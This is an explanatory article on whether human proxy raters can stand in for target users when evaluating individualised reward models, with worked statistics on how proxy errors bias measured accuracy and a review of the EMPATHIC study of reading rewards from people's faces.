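# Human proxy raters as stand-ins for target users in evaluating models of human reward judgements

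## Proxy raters, target users and reward judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly people will rate an outcome or behaviour. Developers use its predictions to train other systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to do more of whatever earns reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement for a single user. The user gives feedback on what the agent does, the reward model learns the user's intentions from it, and the agent trains on the model's rewards, so the user need not comment on every move. If the model predicts the user's judgements badly, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. The model therefore needs testing against human judgements, and the user is the obvious person to provide them. Researchers often turn to other people instead, because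 the intended users are hard to reach, expensive or few.

Suppose Ana watches short clips of a software agent picking apples on a grid it shares with other agents, and labels each clip "respectful" or "not respectful". A model learns from a few of her labels and predicts the rest. Before anyone has tested the predictions, Ana becomes unavailable, and the developers ask Ben to check the model. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built one such model per participant for this kind of label.

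Ana's verdict on a clip is a reward judgement, meaning a person's verdict on how good an outcome or an agent's behaviour is. It can take the form of a label, a rating, a ranking or a choice between two options. Ana is the target user, the person whose reward judgements the model should predict. Ben is a proxy rater: another human who judges, or guesses a judgement, in her place. Her own labels are first-party labels and his are third-party labels. The share of clips on which his label matches hers is his proxy accuracy. (Some writers use the word differently. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, call the reward model itself a proxy for human evaluation.)

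Because the model serves only Ana, it is an individualised reward model, and it matters whose labels are used to test it. *TIGER* (2026) describes separate reward models for several raters of research ideas and compares them on the same rater's labels. On one rater's labels, the model trained on that rater beat a model trained on someone else by 9.03 percentage points; on another's, the margin was 8.35. The raters in both comparisons were language models, so the study shows how to run the comparison but not how large the gap is between people.

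### Four jobs under one name

Asking Ben to "check the model" could mean four different things.

Ben could attempt the model's own task. The developers would show him what the model had to go on, a few of Ana's labels with her reasons, and ask him to predict her labels on new clips. This tests whether anyone can do the task from that information. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, ran a similar "human proxy test", in which they guessed rewards themselves from videos of other people's faces. The test is valid only if Ben sees exactly what the model sees and the developers have at least some of Ana's own labels to check his predictions against. If Ben reliably beats chance, the material he saw contains information about Ana's labels, but failure wouldn't show that the information is missing, because a more perceptive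 person or a model might still find it.

Ben could label fifty clips, and the developers could score the model by how often it agrees with him. Outsiders' labels are common in this field. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), hired annotators usually make the choices from which reward models learn, and an employer can monitor their attention more easily than that of ordinary users. Whether an outsider's labels are valid depends on the subject. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues accept third-party labels where there is an objective answer, such as which words in a text are names, and where outside perception is itself being studied, as with toxic comments. They doubt such labels for private states, which include a person's emotions, opinions and evaluations. Ana's sense of respect is an evaluation, so Ben's labels are valid only to the extent that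 they give the model the same score as her own labels would.

Ben could rate the model's output on Ana's behalf. He sees the model's judgement of a clip, or the behaviour of an agent that learned from the model, and says how well it would suit her. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this third-person evaluation and treat first-person evaluation, by the people the output is meant for, as the gold standard. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three annotators rate answers tailored to other users, but also write that the user should ideally be the judge. Ben's ratings are valid if they rise and fall with the ones Ana would give the same outputs, so he has to know something about her. A checklist can make his work easier. Ma and colleagues gave five annotators a list of each user's requirements and had them score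 answers against it from 1 to 5. But even if Ben applies such a list perfectly, it may leave out something Ana cares about.

Finally, he could take her place in a study of people using the finished system. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of work on technology for disabled people, counts someone as a proxy if they speak to the target user's thoughts, preferences or behaviour in that user's place. Caregivers who take part as caregivers do not count. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) reviewed 85 papers and found that only 16 included at least one participant with a visual impairment. In one of the others, 20 sighted people tried out the equipment in blindfolds. The reviewers reject this practice. A blindfolded person cannot see but lacks the habits of someone who has lived without sight. Stand-ins give a valid result only if they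 act and react like the intended users in whatever the study measures.

Ben may be fit for one of these jobs and useless for another. He only has to interpret the evidence well to attempt the model's task, even if his own tastes are nothing like Ana's. But to replace her in a user study he has to be like her, and skill at inferring her tastes doesn't help.

### "What do you prefer?" and "What would this person prefer?"

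Suppose Ben stands in for Ana, a target user, and provides the judgements used to evaluate the model. The developers can ask him for his own judgement ("Do you find this respectful?") or for a prediction of Ana's ("Would Ana find this respectful?"), and these are different kinds of data.

When Ben answers the question about himself, he reports his own reward judgement, on which he is the authority. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) were given this type of instruction and picked the answer they would prefer to receive. When Ben answers the question about Ana, he is guessing, and he can be wrong because he knows too little about her or because he reasons badly from what he knows, perhaps by applying his own standards instead of hers.

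Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, describe this as the difference between measuring an opinion and estimating one. They study groups, and contrast asking people whether they themselves find a comment toxic with asking what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would. The distinction also holds for a single target, but averaging people's own opinions no longer works there. If the target is a group, the average of its members' own answers approaches the group's view as more of them respond. If the target is Ana, collecting more raters' own answers only gives a better estimate of what raters like Ben think on average. Averaging their guesses about Ana is more promising, though any error the guessers share remains in the average. Amin and colleagues found one such error when people systematically underestimated how much of a group would call a comment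 toxic.

Medical researchers have worked with a similar pair of instructions for years, because carers often report on patients who cannot speak for themselves. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. A carer answering a "proxy-person" question estimates how much pain the patient would say they are in, while a carer answering a "proxy-proxy" question says how much pain they themselves think the patient is in. Neither is the same as "What do you prefer?", since the carer is judging the patient's state in both. The nearest equivalent of a proxy-proxy question for Ben would be "Which behaviour do you think is better for Ana?", and his sincere answer might differ from her own choice.

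The wording of the instructions seems to affect how closely proxies' ratings match those of the people they stand in for. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, pooled 96 articles on quality of life in dementia. Proxies' ratings differed from patients' own by an average of 0.250 standard deviations when proxies answered as they thought the patient would, and by 0.532 when they gave their own view. But only two of the studies used both instructions, so some of that difference may come from different patients, carers and questionnaires. Dagne and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed and say nobody has established whether proxies keep to the perspective they are given. Some people apparently can't do so. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a project on judging the empathy of AI replies, annotators fell back on stereotypes when they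 had to react as unfamiliar characters, including elite climbers and people with rare diseases.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a prediction matches the label. If Ana labels ten clips and the model matches her labels on eight, its accuracy is 80%. For choices between two options, accuracy is usually the share of choices in which the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose.

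Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose Ana calls eight of the ten clips respectful, and the model labels all ten respectful. Its accuracy is 80%, even though it identifies neither of the disrespectful clips. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on each of her labels. Here the model gets 100% on the eight respectful clips and 0% on the other two, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

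Cohen's kappa compares two raters and allows for the agreement they would reach by luck. Write *p* for the share of cases on which they agree and *e* for the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Let Ana and Ben each call eight clips respectful and two not, and agree on eight of the ten. Chance alone would have them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the clips, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Had both split the clips five and five and still agreed on eight, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.6. The same 80% can thus look middling or fairly good, which is a reason for caution when comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of labels.

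Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a fixed number of raters, usually more than two. For example, three people might give each of four clips one of two labels. They all choose the first label for one clip and the second label for another, and they split two to one on the remaining clips, once in each direction. All pairs of raters agree on a unanimous clip and one pair in three agrees on a split clip, so average agreement is two thirds. Each label is used half the time, so chance agreement is one half, and kappa is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3.

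Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. If Ana ranks three clips A, B, C from best to worst and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they order two of the three possible pairs the same way (A above B, A above C) and one the opposite way. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in conflict, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1) / 3, or one third. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and averages 0 for random rankings. With three items it is coarse because only four values are possible.

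### Reliability and validity

A kappa's meaning depends on whose labels it compares. Suppose a second proxy, Carla, labels the same clips as Ben and nearly always agrees with him. Their kappa measures reliability, the consistency of ratings across raters or occasions. Validity is how far ratings measure what they are supposed to measure, in this case Ana's judgement, and only a comparison with Ana can show it directly. Ben and Carla may both think it fine for the agent to take a neighbour's apples if it also clears up some rubbish. If Ana disagrees, their labels for such clips will be consistent but won't match her judgement.

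Zhang and colleagues found such a gap when they asked three people and five language models to decide which facts about a user should affect an answer. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.597 against 0.426, but kappa between models and people was 0.300. Selecting raters for consistency would therefore have favoured the models and given poorer agreement with human judgement. The three people were not the users in question either, so even their kappa measures agreement among raters rather than agreement with the users.

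Ana's label can serve as the standard even if she judges poorly. *Toward mindfulness in quality-of-life research* argues that when patient and proxy differ, researchers presume the proxy is at fault, although patients' ratings can be biased too. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find out how ill someone is, but it has less force for a model of Ana's judgements, because the model is meant to predict them whether or not they are biased. A more awkward problem is that Ana may judge the same item differently when asked again. Retest consistency is how often a person repeats their earlier judgement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

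A figure like that limits what any proxy or model can achieve, but the limit is higher than 68%. If Ana gave her usual answer to every two-way question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, she would repeat herself in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Someone who always predicted her usual answer would match a single set of her labels 80% of the time, and nobody could expect to do better.

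### Three questions about Ben

Ben is a valid proxy for Ana if the developers would reach the same verdict on the model with his help as with hers. Leike and colleagues expect that models can learn what people intend, based on the intuition that most humans can learn this about each other. If the intuition holds for something as particular as Ana's idea of respect, Ben should do well. Few researchers have tested this on reward models, but many more have compared people's own judgements with a substitute's in search, conversation, emotion and medicine, where the substitute often has different information and a different job from Ben's.

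The answer may depend on who Ana and Ben are. A model that averages 70% across participants might reach 90% for one and 50% for another, and proxies may differ just as widely in how well they understand a given person. Studying only Ana and Ben would not show how much results vary across participants or proxies.

If Ben struggles with the same clips as Ana, the developers can use his hesitation to decide which clips to save for her return, even when his labels aren't useful. Otherwise, he may be confidently wrong on clips that she finds easy, and the developers won't be able to detect this from his confidence or a respectable average.

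## How proxy errors change a model's measured accuracy

Suppose a model predicts Ana's labels correctly on 80% of clips, and Ben, who is also guessing her labels, gets 70% of them right. If the developers score the model against Ben's labels, it will get neither 80% nor 70%. With only two labels, the model matches Ben when both are right about Ana, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to give. Write *a* for the model's accuracy on Ana's labels and *q* for Ben's proxy accuracy. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the clips Ben gets wrong than on any others. Then the model matches Ben with probability

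*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

which here is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The model is wrong about Ana on 20% of clips, but it looks wrong on 38%.

The same formula can be written as

score − ½ = (2*q* − 1)(*a* − ½)

so Ben's errors pull every score towards 50%. With *q* = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.4. A perfect model would score 70%, and two models 10 points apart on Ana's labels would be 4 points apart on Ben's. They would still come out in the right order, as they would with any proxy who beats chance, but the developers would need about six times as many clips to detect the difference. (With more than two labels the score drops further, because two wrong answers needn't match. If there were four labels and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three, the model would score 58%.)

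Developers who know *q* can correct for Ben's errors by solving for *a*, which gives (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.8. But they can only learn *q* from Ana, and a small error in *q* can change the estimate a lot. They would put the model's accuracy at 74% if they believed Ben was right 75% of the time, and at 90% if they believed he was right 65% of the time.

### When the model and the proxy make the same mistakes

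The independence assumption is convenient but often false. Call the model above Model A. Model B gives the same label as Ben on 95% of clips and the opposite label on a random 5%. It matches Ana's label when it agrees with Ben and he is right (0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665), or when it disagrees with him and he is wrong (0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015), so it matches her labels 68% of the time. Model A is more accurate on Ana's labels (80% to 68%), but Model B is more accurate on Ben's (95% to 62%). Collecting more labels from Ben would only make the developers more confident in Model B, which is worse at predicting Ana's labels.

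B could overtake A with less overlap than this between its errors and Ben's. If the errors were independent, B would be wrong on 32% of the clips Ben gets wrong, the same rate as on the other clips, and would score 57% against Ben's labels. If B were instead wrong on 40% of the clips Ben gets wrong, and enough better on the rest to keep its accuracy on Ana's labels at 68%, it would score 62% against Ben's, level with A. With any more overlap, B would score higher than A despite being the worse model.

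Errors can overlap just because one label is common. If Ana calls 80% of clips respectful, a model and a proxy who both call everything respectful are each 80% accurate. The formula for independent errors predicts a match on 68% of clips, but they match on all of them. Overlap is also likely if the developers train a model on labels from hired annotators and then hire similar people to test it, since the model will have learned the annotators' usual mistakes about Ana.

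A proxy can also share a bias with the model being tested, which raises the model's measured accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared an answer that drew on their personal memories with one that did not. On the pairs where they had a strong preference, they chose the memory-based answer 45.0% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a ready-made reward model that could see the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, these rates alone would make the reward model agree with the language-model judge on about 61% of pairs, but with the participants on only 47%. The judge and the reward model are both machines, but a human proxy who has just read a list of facts about Ana might also overrate an answer that mentions them.

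### False differences between participants

Proxies vary in how well they know the person they stand in for, and this affects the model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for Ana and for a second target user, David. Ana's proxy is her sister, who is right 90% of the time, and David's is a stranger, who is right 60% of the time. The model scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% for Ana and 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% for David. The whole 18-point gap comes from the proxies, but the developers might conclude that the model has failed to learn what David wants.

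Proxy errors can also hide real differences in accuracy. If the model were 70% accurate for Ana and 90% accurate for David, but Ana's proxy were 90% accurate and David's were 70% accurate, the model's measured accuracy would be 66% for both.

The adjustment used above for Ben corrects for the proxy's errors and gives 80% for both Ana and David. Dividing each score by the proxy's accuracy, the most a perfect model could get, gives 82% for Ana and 93% for David. Both figures are too high, and they make the model look better for David. However, the correct adjustment also multiplies chance variation by 1 / (2*q* − 1), which is 5 for David's proxy. With fifty clips, a score near 56% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the corrected figure has one of about 35. Fifty ratings from a stranger with 60% accuracy therefore give the developers little information about how well the model works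 for David, even if they know the 60% exactly.

### Adding more proxies

If proxies make independent errors, a majority vote among them is more accurate than any one of them. When each proxy is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three proxies, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. The measured accuracy of a model that is truly 80% accurate is 67%, 70% and 75% against these panels, and approaches 80% as the panel grows.

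This relies on each proxy being wrong about different clips. Suppose instead that one clip in five shows the agent taking a neighbour's apples and clearing up some rubbish, and that outsiders tend to misread Ana on these clips. Each proxy is right 30% of the time on these clips and 80% of the time on the rest, which still gives 70% overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). But as the panel grows, its majority becomes almost always wrong on the apple-and-rubbish clips and almost always right on the others, so its accuracy settles at 80%. A perfect model of Ana would score 80% against this panel, while a model that reproduced the outsiders' view would score 100%.

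Agreement within the panel won't reveal the mistake. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that agreement statistics detect random errors, which differ each time someone repeats the labelling, but not systematic errors, which stay the same.

### When the target user changes her mind

Ana's own labels contain errors of a sort, if the model is supposed to predict her usual judgement and she sometimes gives a different one. In effect, her labels from a single session are a proxy for her usual view. If she gives her usual answer with probability *s*, independently each time, the error formula with *s* in place of both *a* and *q* gives her retest consistency:

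*r* = *s*² + (1 − *s*)²

For the ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, *r* was 68.0%, which makes *s* 80%, the ceiling mentioned earlier.

That calculation assumed the person was equally changeable on every question. Suppose instead that Ana has a firm view on 36% of questions and picks at random between the two answers on the other 64%. She still repeats herself 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but nobody can expect to predict more than 68% of her answers, because any prediction of a random answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. These two cases are the extremes, so for two-way choices, a retest rate of *r* puts the ceiling between *r* and (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2.

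Participants who had called one answer "much better" chose the same side again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), against 17 of 29 (58.6%) for those who had called it "slightly better". The corresponding ceilings on a model's accuracy are 74–85% and 59–71%. Because slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers tested their model only on strong ones, which made up 291 of the 821 judgements that passed their quality checks. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. It could still improve by about 12 points if the true ceiling is nearer 85%, but hardly at all if it is nearer 74%. The model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, so some choices may be much more stable than others.

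The retest figures are rough. Even if the 46 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate for strong preferences could plausibly be from 60% to 84%, and the uncertainty is greater because the comparisons come from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and anyone who did so on the second visit counted as not repeating their choice, so some of the inconsistency is indifference rather than a change of mind.

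Ana's inconsistency also makes the correction for Ben's errors unreliable. Suppose the model matches her usual view on 80% of clips, Ben matches it on 70%, and Ana gives her usual answer 80% of the time. The model scores 62% against Ben, as before. The developers then compare Ben's labels with Ana's from one session and find that he matches 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them. Using 0.62 for *q*, they calculate the model's accuracy as (0.62 + 0.62 − 1) / 0.24, which is 100%. The correction fails because the errors of the model and Ben are no longer independent. When Ana departs from her usual view on a clip where both match it, both are marked wrong. The developers could avoid this by asking Ana about the same clips more than once and allowing for her retest consistency.

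### Borrowing tests meant for machine judges

Researchers who use language models to rate the output of other AI systems (LLM-as-a-judge) also need to know when a substitute's labels are good enough. Their statistical methods mostly don't depend on the substitute being a machine, so they are relevant to human proxies too.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that some items have more than one reasonable rating, which they call rating indeterminacy. They distinguish three reasons why people's labels vary: people interpret the item differently, make careless errors, or find several labels reasonable and have to pick one. Ana and Ben could have identical views and still give different labels for the last reason. Suppose that on 70 clips out of 100 they both think only one label is reasonable, and it is the same label.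 On the other 30 they both think either label is reasonable, but when forced to choose, Ana says "respectful" 80% of the time and Ben 20%. They will match on about 32% of those 30 clips, so Ben's proxy accuracy will be about 80%. A model that learned Ana's habit for borderline clips would lose accuracy when scored against Ben's labels, even though he would find its labels reasonable.

One remedy is to let raters select every label they find reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. Another is to add an option such as "maybe" for raters to use whenever both labels seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from yes-or-no answers alone how many people would have accepted both labels, even if nobody makes careless errors. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.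 Careless errors by raters harmed the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, especially when people and machines tended to settle borderline cases in opposite directions. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a proxy's independent errors shrink the differences between models but do not change their order.

A case study by Guerdan and colleagues used human toxicity ratings of online comments to choose among five language models. The human raters had to pick one option, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how many people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. If the figure was 30%, the usual method of comparing each model with the majority label selected a model that made the same allow-or-block decisions as people on 55% of comments, although another model would have matched them on 84%. If the figure was zero, the usual method chose the best model.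 The study shows how much the choice of model can depend on this figure, but nobody had measured it, so the study does not show that the usual method chose badly for these comments. The same lesson applies to human proxies, except that a test of Ben needs Ana's own response set for each clip, whereas Guerdan and colleagues want to recover the spread of views in a population.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a pass-or-fail test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that person better matches the remaining annotators. Let *f* be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and *h* the share on which the person does at least as well as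 the model. The model wins against that person if *f* is significantly greater than *h* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one language model passed.

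In this form the test is unsuitable for Ana, because it measures a judge against the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as "respectful" and "not respectful", the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. Ben could always give that answer and still be useless as a stand-in for someone who disagrees with the majority.

Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for cases where only one expert is available. The expert's labels become the standard, and the test compares how well the machine and non-experts match them. Ana can take the expert's place, with Ben as the candidate and some other outsiders as his competitors. The difference *f* − *h* is then Ben's proxy accuracy minus the other outsider's. This is a sensible way to choose among proxies, but it doesn't establish that any of them is good enough. With ε at 0.1 and enough clips, Ben could pass with 55%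 accuracy against outsiders who manage 60%, and an 80% accurate model would score 53% on his labels. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak competitors make a candidate look good. Also, ε is an allowance for differences in cost, so it should be zero if Ben and the other outsiders are paid the same.

A recent successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), replaces one of three human labels on each item with the machine's and checks whether disagreement grows by more than 10%. Different people can label different items, as usually happens when many raters each make a few judgements. In the simulations, the "humans" are a pool of annotators and the "LLM" is a single candidate. Omar and colleagues note that nothing about either is specific to people or machines, so a human proxy such as Ben could be the candidate.

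He would still face the same difficulty as before, because the test measures whether a candidate preserves what the pool agrees on. When Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with a large and a small group of differing views, a candidate that followed the small group rarely passed if the large group dominated. A proxy who understood Ana perfectly could therefore fail because she is unusual. With real ratings of chatbot safety, by contrast, four language models passed against the whole pool, but three of them failed against Latinx raters alone. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the candidate shares with the pool, the kind of error that let Model B beat Model A.

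Reward judgements may be poorly suited to any test of this kind. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when agreement among people is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to Fleiss' kappa, because there is then too little agreement to preserve. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, including 0.12 for choices between generated images and 0.04 for generated videos.

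Low agreement among people can also make a substitute look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues examined a task in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. On one set of items, a language model's agreement with the human majority (0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha) was slightly higher than people's agreement with one another (0.72). On the most disputed items, the model scored 0.39 and people scored 0.04, but on items where all five people agreed, the model reached only 0.85 against their 1.00. Part of that last gap comes from how the items were selected, since choosing unanimous items guarantees a human score of 1.00, and a sixth person would probably have scored lower too. The researchers' advice to report results separately for disputed and undisputed items is still useful for proxies. For a single target user such as Ana, the equivalent is to separate the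 clips on which she repeats her judgement from those on which she doesn't.

All of these checks on Ben need some labels from Ana, and the developers can also use those labels to correct the model's score directly. Guerdan and colleagues mention a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of trusted labels with a larger set from a substitute. In its simplest form, Ben labels 1,000 clips, and he and Ana both label another 100. The developers calculate how much the model's score on the 100 changes when they switch from Ben's labels to Ana's, and add that change to its score on the 1,000. Unlike the correction based on *q*, this works even if Ben and the model make the same mistakes. For Model B, the change would be about −27 points, which would lower its score from 95% to 68%.

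How much Ben's thousand labels help depends on his accuracy. Using only Ana's 100 labels, the developers would estimate Model A's 80% accuracy with a standard error of 4 points. Adding labels from a proxy who is right 95% of the time would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points. Adding labels from Ben, who is right 70% of the time, would raise it to about 5.4 points because the correction for his errors is so noisy. Giving his labels less weight would avoid making the estimate worse but would improve it little.

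## A test in which people read reward from others' faces

Few researchers have had a person attempt a reward model's task and published the result. Cui and colleagues did so in 2020, as part of a project called EMPATHIC. They wanted to build a model that could estimate from someone's face how good or bad an event was for that person. An agent could then learn from its user's implicit feedback, meaning frowns, nods and other reactions that people give without intending to instruct anyone. Before building the model, the researchers tried the task themselves.

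### The films

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around an 8 × 8 grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. These amounts were real money for the participants, who each started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged their final chips for a gift card. The researchers hoped this would make participants want the outcomes that the taxi's reward function rewarded. The payouts could then serve as the correct answers for anyone trying to infer rewards from the participants' faces.

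Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes", to discourage them from performing for the camera. Participants practised driving the taxi themselves so that they understood the game. They also chose a vehicle. The choice did not affect how the vehicle drove, but it might make them care more about its success.

The taxi drove badly on purpose. After each collision or pickup it chose at random which of the three kinds of object to head for next, and at every step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. Its route therefore revealed little about which objects were valuable. (It may have revealed something, since two of its three driving policies treated parked cars as the worst object and none treated passengers that way.)

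### Six authors guess the rewards

Six of the authors each watched one shortened episode from every participant. They saw the participant's face next to a disguised version of the game, in which coloured blocks replaced the passengers, roadblocks and cars. They then ranked the three colours by how much they thought each was worth. Each ranking's score was its Kendall's tau against the true order of payouts.

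Each proxy ranked three colours for each of 17 participants, giving 51 pairs of colours to order. The number of correct pairs in this table follows from the published tau values. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the proxy were ranking at random.

| Proxy | Mean tau | Pairs in the right order | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 40 of 51 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 33 of 51 | 0.059 |
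| 3 | 0.255 | 32 of 51 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 31 of 51 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 28 of 51 | 0.319 |
| 6 | −0.176 | 21 of 51 | 0.179 |
| All six | 0.209 | 185 of 306 | 0.078 |

Testing six people makes it more likely that at least one will score well by chance, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six. Only the first proxy passed the stricter threshold of 0.0083.

The results are weak, partly because the test is so coarse. Random rankings of three items give a tau of 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.638. Dividing by the square root of 17 gives a standard error of about 0.155 for a proxy's mean. Someone guessing at random would average between −0.3 and 0.3 about 95% of the time, and five of the six proxies fell within that range. But the test would also miss many people with real skill. A proxy with a true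 average of 0.3, equivalent to ordering 65% of pairs correctly, would fall short of the ordinary threshold about half the time and of the stricter one about three times in four.

The overall mean of 0.209 is harder to interpret. If all 102 rankings were independent guesses, the mean would have a standard error of 0.063, and 0.209 would be more than three standard errors above zero. The published *p*-value of 0.078 indicates much weaker evidence. The researchers probably averaged the six proxies' scores for each participant and treated the 17 participants as the sample. If so, the proxies must have tended to do well or badly on the same participants, because otherwise averaging their scores would have removed more of the noise.

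The first proxy's score is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for six proxies having tried. Cui and colleagues conclude that the faces contained enough information to rank the rewards and that people differ in how well they can use it. A rough calculation also supports the second conclusion, since six equally skilled proxies would produce scores this spread out only about 3% of the time.

The first proxy may have been able to do little more than tell gains from losses. Without seeing the game, two of the authors marked seven gestures in the films (smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls). Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically about a second and a half after the event, but gestures around a $1 loss looked much like those around a $5 loss. A proxy who always identified the passenger but guessed between the two hazards would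 average 0.67, halfway between 1 and 1/3, which is already higher than 0.569. Smiles were common but not strongly linked to gains or losses, so a proxy who took them for approval would often have been wrong.

### The learned mapping

The model, which Cui and colleagues call a reaction mapping, takes video of the face as input and receives no information about the taxi or the grid. An existing program, OpenFace 2.0, converts each video frame into measurements of head position and of facial action units, which are small muscle movements such as raising a brow. To detect nods and shakes, the researchers subtract a running average from the head position and use a Fourier transform to measure how quickly the head moves back and forth. They then merge neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each measurement. The final version uses 13 merged frames starting at the event, so it can make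 a prediction only after the person has had time to react.

A small neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each possible reward for the event (+6, −1 or −5). Training penalises it for choosing the wrong reward, and penalises it further for confusing a gain with a loss. It is also trained to predict which gestures the two authors marked, a side task meant to help it learn from a small number of films.

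The last step combines all the events in an episode. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three kinds of object, and the researchers use Bayes' rule to compare them:

*P*(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *x*, *m*) *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is one of the six assignments, *x* is the participant's reactions and *q* is the events that took place. All six assignments start out equally likely. If a participant nods after most yellow blocks and frowns after most red ones, assignments that give yellow the +6 become more probable. The model's answer is the most probable assignment at the end of the episode, so a few misread expressions need not make it wrong.

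The researchers held out one of each participant's three episodes for the final test, trained the model four times on the rest, and averaged the results. Its rankings were better than chance (*p* = 0.0024), and remained so without the gesture-marking side task (*p* = 0.0207). The model could therefore interpret new reactions from people in its training data. The researchers trained one model on everyone's films, although they expected that fitting it to particular users would work better.

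They also scored the model separately for each participant. These scores are rough, because each comes from one episode and can take only four values. A low score could mean that the participant's face is hard to read or that the episode produced few clear reactions.

A later trial with ten new people also gave mixed results. They watched a taxi that changed its behaviour in response to their faces. The taxi earned more than one driving at random in nine sessions, and in seven, the assignment of values to objects that it finally rated most likely would have led it to drive well. It gave a high probability to passengers being the most valuable objects in only three sessions. The authors ran the sessions at home during the COVID-19 pandemic with unpaid friends, who therefore had less reason to care how the taxi did.

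The mapping also carried over to another task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm put objects into a recycling bin, and the researchers used a modified version of the model to score how positive their reactions were. Averaged across participants, these scores ranked eight sequences of movements in roughly the right order (tau = 0.70, *p* = 0.034). The averaged ranking could be accurate even if the model misread several participants, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a particular user.

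### Did the proxies and the model fail on the same people?

Cui and colleagues also trained the model on the remaining films and tested it on the 17 episodes the proxies had watched. With a few exceptions, it did well on the participants the proxies had read successfully and badly on those they had found difficult. The researchers do not give a correlation.

The obvious explanation is that some people show little on their faces, but the problem could also be the particular episode, because each participant contributed only one to this comparison. Some participants may also have felt differently about the events from what the payouts implied, which would make both the proxies and the model look less accurate. The model was also not developed independently of the proxies, because the authors used their experience as proxies to choose which gestures to mark, then trained the model to detect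 them.

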